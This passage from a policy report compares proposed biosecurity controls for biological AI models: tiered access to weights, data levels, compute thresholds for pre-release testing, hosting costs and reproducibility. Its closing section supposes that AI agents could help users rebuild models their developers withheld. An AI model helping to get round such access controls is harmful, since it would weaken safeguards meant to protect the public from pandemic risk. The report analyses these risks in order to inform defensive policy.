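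Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing rules for asking whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because scientists cannot apply that vague test consistently. But their own definitions of the data levels use the same phrase. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the board to replace it with lists of virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data. Until then, two committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

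The rules would apply only to new data, since published files can't realistically be recalled. They would also stop applying to data on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when laboratories need to share results quickly. This exemption needs a clear trigger, because if officials debated it for a month, the restrictions would remain in place during the weeks when open data was most valuable.

### Which models to test before release

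Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and others had already argued in *Science* in August 2024 that governments should require safety evaluations of advanced biological models before release. They wanted the requirement to cover only the models most likely to be dangerous, meaning those trained with very large amounts of computing power or on sensitive data.

The US AI Safety Institute asked for advice on the same problem that October. Its request for information covered AI models that help analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. The institute asked which methods and benchmarks could measure the dangers of these models, and whether tests designed for chatbots, such as red-teaming, would work on them.

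The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied that the institute's definition covered many harmless models. It recommended scrutiny for a model that met any one of these conditions:

- Its developer claims that it has a dangerous capability.
- It learned from highly sensitive biological data.
- It took more than 10²³ FLOP to train.

The *Science* article and the Johns Hopkins centre give similar advice, but they are not independent, because Pannu, a leading author of the article, works at the centre. A developer can easily avoid the first condition by not disclosing what its model might do. The second works only if officials can find out what the model was trained on, and the centre asked the institute to develop tools for detecting sensitive data. Evo 2 would have qualified on its compute alone.

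Johns Hopkins thought evaluators could reuse tests that developers already run to show how well their models work. ESM3's developers, for example, had run a standard test of protein predictions on the versions with and without viral data. The centre wanted the government or another outside body to provide ready-made tests so that each university laboratory would not have to write its own. Published research would be reviewed first to identify the models worth testing. A safety institute could sensibly do this work, and it can also keep the most sensitive test questions secret.

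Johns Hopkins also asked for guidelines on sharing the weights of dangerous models. In January 2025 the institute published a second draft of its general guidelines on the misuse of AI models, with new material on chemical and biological risks. It is unclear how much the replies influenced that draft, which was much less specific than the release policy Johns Hopkins wanted.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) argues that the 30 days the June 2026 executive order allows for pre-release testing are a poor guide for biology. It proposes delaying release until a defined task is complete, such as an independent audit or an update to the software that screens DNA orders. This gives the delay a purpose, but a slow auditor could hold up a harmless model for a year. A final deadline, which a reviewer could extend only by giving reasons,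 would reduce that risk.

### Two models under the proposed rules

The table applies each scheme's criteria to two example models. The first predicts the shapes of proteins, and its developer trained it on published protein sequences and structures. The second learned from viruses that infect humans, and its developer trained it on viral genomes and new laboratory measurements of how different variants behave.

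| Decision | Structure predictor | Virus model |
|---|---|---|
| Release the weights and code (NTI) | To anyone, at level 1 | To legitimate users with a specific project, at level 4 |
| Offer an API (NTI) | To anyone | To legitimate users with a reason |
| Release the new data (Biosecurity Data Levels) | Not applicable, because the data is already public | Level 3, or level 4 for variants worse than the natural virus |
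| Evaluate before release (Johns Hopkins) | Only if it took more than 10²³ FLOP or has a claimed dangerous capability | Yes, whatever its size |

All the schemes treat the virus model as the more dangerous one, but they disagree about whether scientists should be able to download its weights. NTI would let an approved scientist do so. Bloomfield and colleagues would have the secure environment block the export of raw weights for models trained on its most hazardous data. Their rule is safer because weights are easier to steal from a scientist's laptop than from a guarded server, but it makes the scientist depend on the server's owner for every later experiment.

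The verdicts would change if the virus model's developer had used only published data. The data levels cover only new data, so on their own they would leave the model unrestricted. NTI's framework would still apply, although the model might drop to a lower level without its new measurements. Johns Hopkins would ask for an evaluation if the published data was sensitive enough.

The examples of level 1 data include viral protein structures predicted by a model. Anyone could download the structure predictor, but a laboratory that used it on a newly discovered virus would have to control access to the results. Others with the virus's sequence could make the same predictions, so restricting the structures would add little unless the sequence was also restricted.

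Developers do not follow either scheme exactly. Google DeepMind lets anyone use AlphaFold 3, its newer structure predictor, through a server, but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model of viral proteins, notes that the server blocks predictions for certain viruses. Carter and Butchello's level 1 would require neither restriction. Commercial interests probably explain part of the difference, since a drug company that could download AlphaFold 3 freely would have less reason to pay for Google's help.

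A model that only scores existing sequences poses less risk than one that can also write new ones, but the developer of the virus model could not justify level 1 on that basis alone, because NTI's list of possible misuses includes predicting a pathogen's properties.

### Reproducibility and academic credit

Restrictions can reduce the practical benefits of open science. If a laboratory claims that its model predicts the effects of mutations, other scientists need to repeat the test, look for errors and build on the work. Most journals and many funders therefore require authors to share data and tools, and several developers told Carter and Butchello that they had to negotiate over what to withhold.

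Supporters of managed access reply that checking a result is a legitimate reason to receive a model. A reviewer could get the full weights or run the tests in a secure environment without the developer publishing anything. A Microsoft team that published its tests of DNA order screening in *Science* set a precedent by making its most sensitive data and tools available in tiers through an international biosecurity body.

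This works well in the months around publication, but less well for a scientist who wants to repeat the work ten years later, after the developer has changed the model or closed the server. Hosts could deal with this by keeping every version that a published paper relied on and leaving a copy of each with a national archive.

Restricting access could also hurt scientists' academic careers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, explains that universities took years to start rewarding open-source software. Most committees would not give the same credit for a model that requires a login. A young scientist who follows NTI's advice could lose out to a rival who publishes everything.

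NTI's proposals only partly address this problem. A hosting platform could record how many scientists use a model, which would give a committee a figure to consider, and funders could make managed access a condition of grants for high-risk work. A committee would then see restricted access as meeting a requirement rather than as a failure to share. The problem also affects few people, because most biological models would remain open.

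### The cost of hosting

After release, a free download costs a laboratory almost nothing, while an API needs computers, security updates and someone to answer questions. Renting a single H100 chip for a year at $2 an hour costs about $17,500, more than three times the cost of training the small protein model. The research grant may have ended by the time these bills are due.

Checking users also takes a lot of staff time when a model is popular. If 10,000 people applied and each check took 15 minutes, the work would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half for one person. Carter and Butchello's level 2 checks are partly automatic, which would greatly reduce that time. The slow checks at levels 3 and 4 would apply to few tools, most of which have few users.

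Shared platforms are the most convincing reply, because one team could run the servers and check users for dozens of laboratories. Governments could pay for them, but one of NTI's interviewees feared that scientists who gave their names might become targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign users might also avoid a platform run by an American national laboratory. A research charity or an international body would therefore be a better host than a safety institute with close ties to the security services.

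### Thin evidence of harm

There is no public evidence that anyone has caused an outbreak with a biological AI model. Making a virus still takes laboratory skill, and the evidence on data levels comes from computer tests, not from real attempts at misuse. Critics can fairly ask why scientists should accept limits that will hinder their work to prevent a harm that may never happen.

Pannu replied in an interview with Axios that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes without knowing when they might happen. A pandemic could kill millions of people. Proof of the danger may come only after a release, as NTIA recognised for open weights in general.

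That argument justifies some precautions, but it could justify almost any restriction if nobody weighed the drawbacks. It is strongest for measures that impose little burden, such as asking people to register before they download a general genome model, and for restricting a small amount of exceptionally dangerous data. It is much weaker for restricting all of data level 1. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to revisit the rules regularly. A stricter version would make each restriction expire after, say, three years unless the board found new evidence for keeping it.

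### Agents that could rebuild what developers withhold

AI agents may weaken all of these controls. If a developer withholds a model, a capable agent might help someone assemble a substitute from published papers and open tools. A restriction that would have held back most users in 2024 may therefore delay them for much less time in 2027.

This objection applies mainly to code, because agents are good at programming and the ideas behind a model are usually public. It applies less to new laboratory measurements, which require trained staff and real organisms. Bloomfield and colleagues argue similarly for controlling data, since computing and programming skills are becoming easier to get while biological data remains expensive. If they are right, a government with limited money should protect the most dangerous new data before it spends much on restricting code.

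Some of NTI's interviewees thought that even basic access checks would make it harder for automated agents to use a hosted tool. *From prompts to genomes* describes a 2026 consensus paper that recommends combining controls on sensitive data and access with safety tests and the screening of DNA orders. Screening would still apply if an agent had rebuilt a restricted model.
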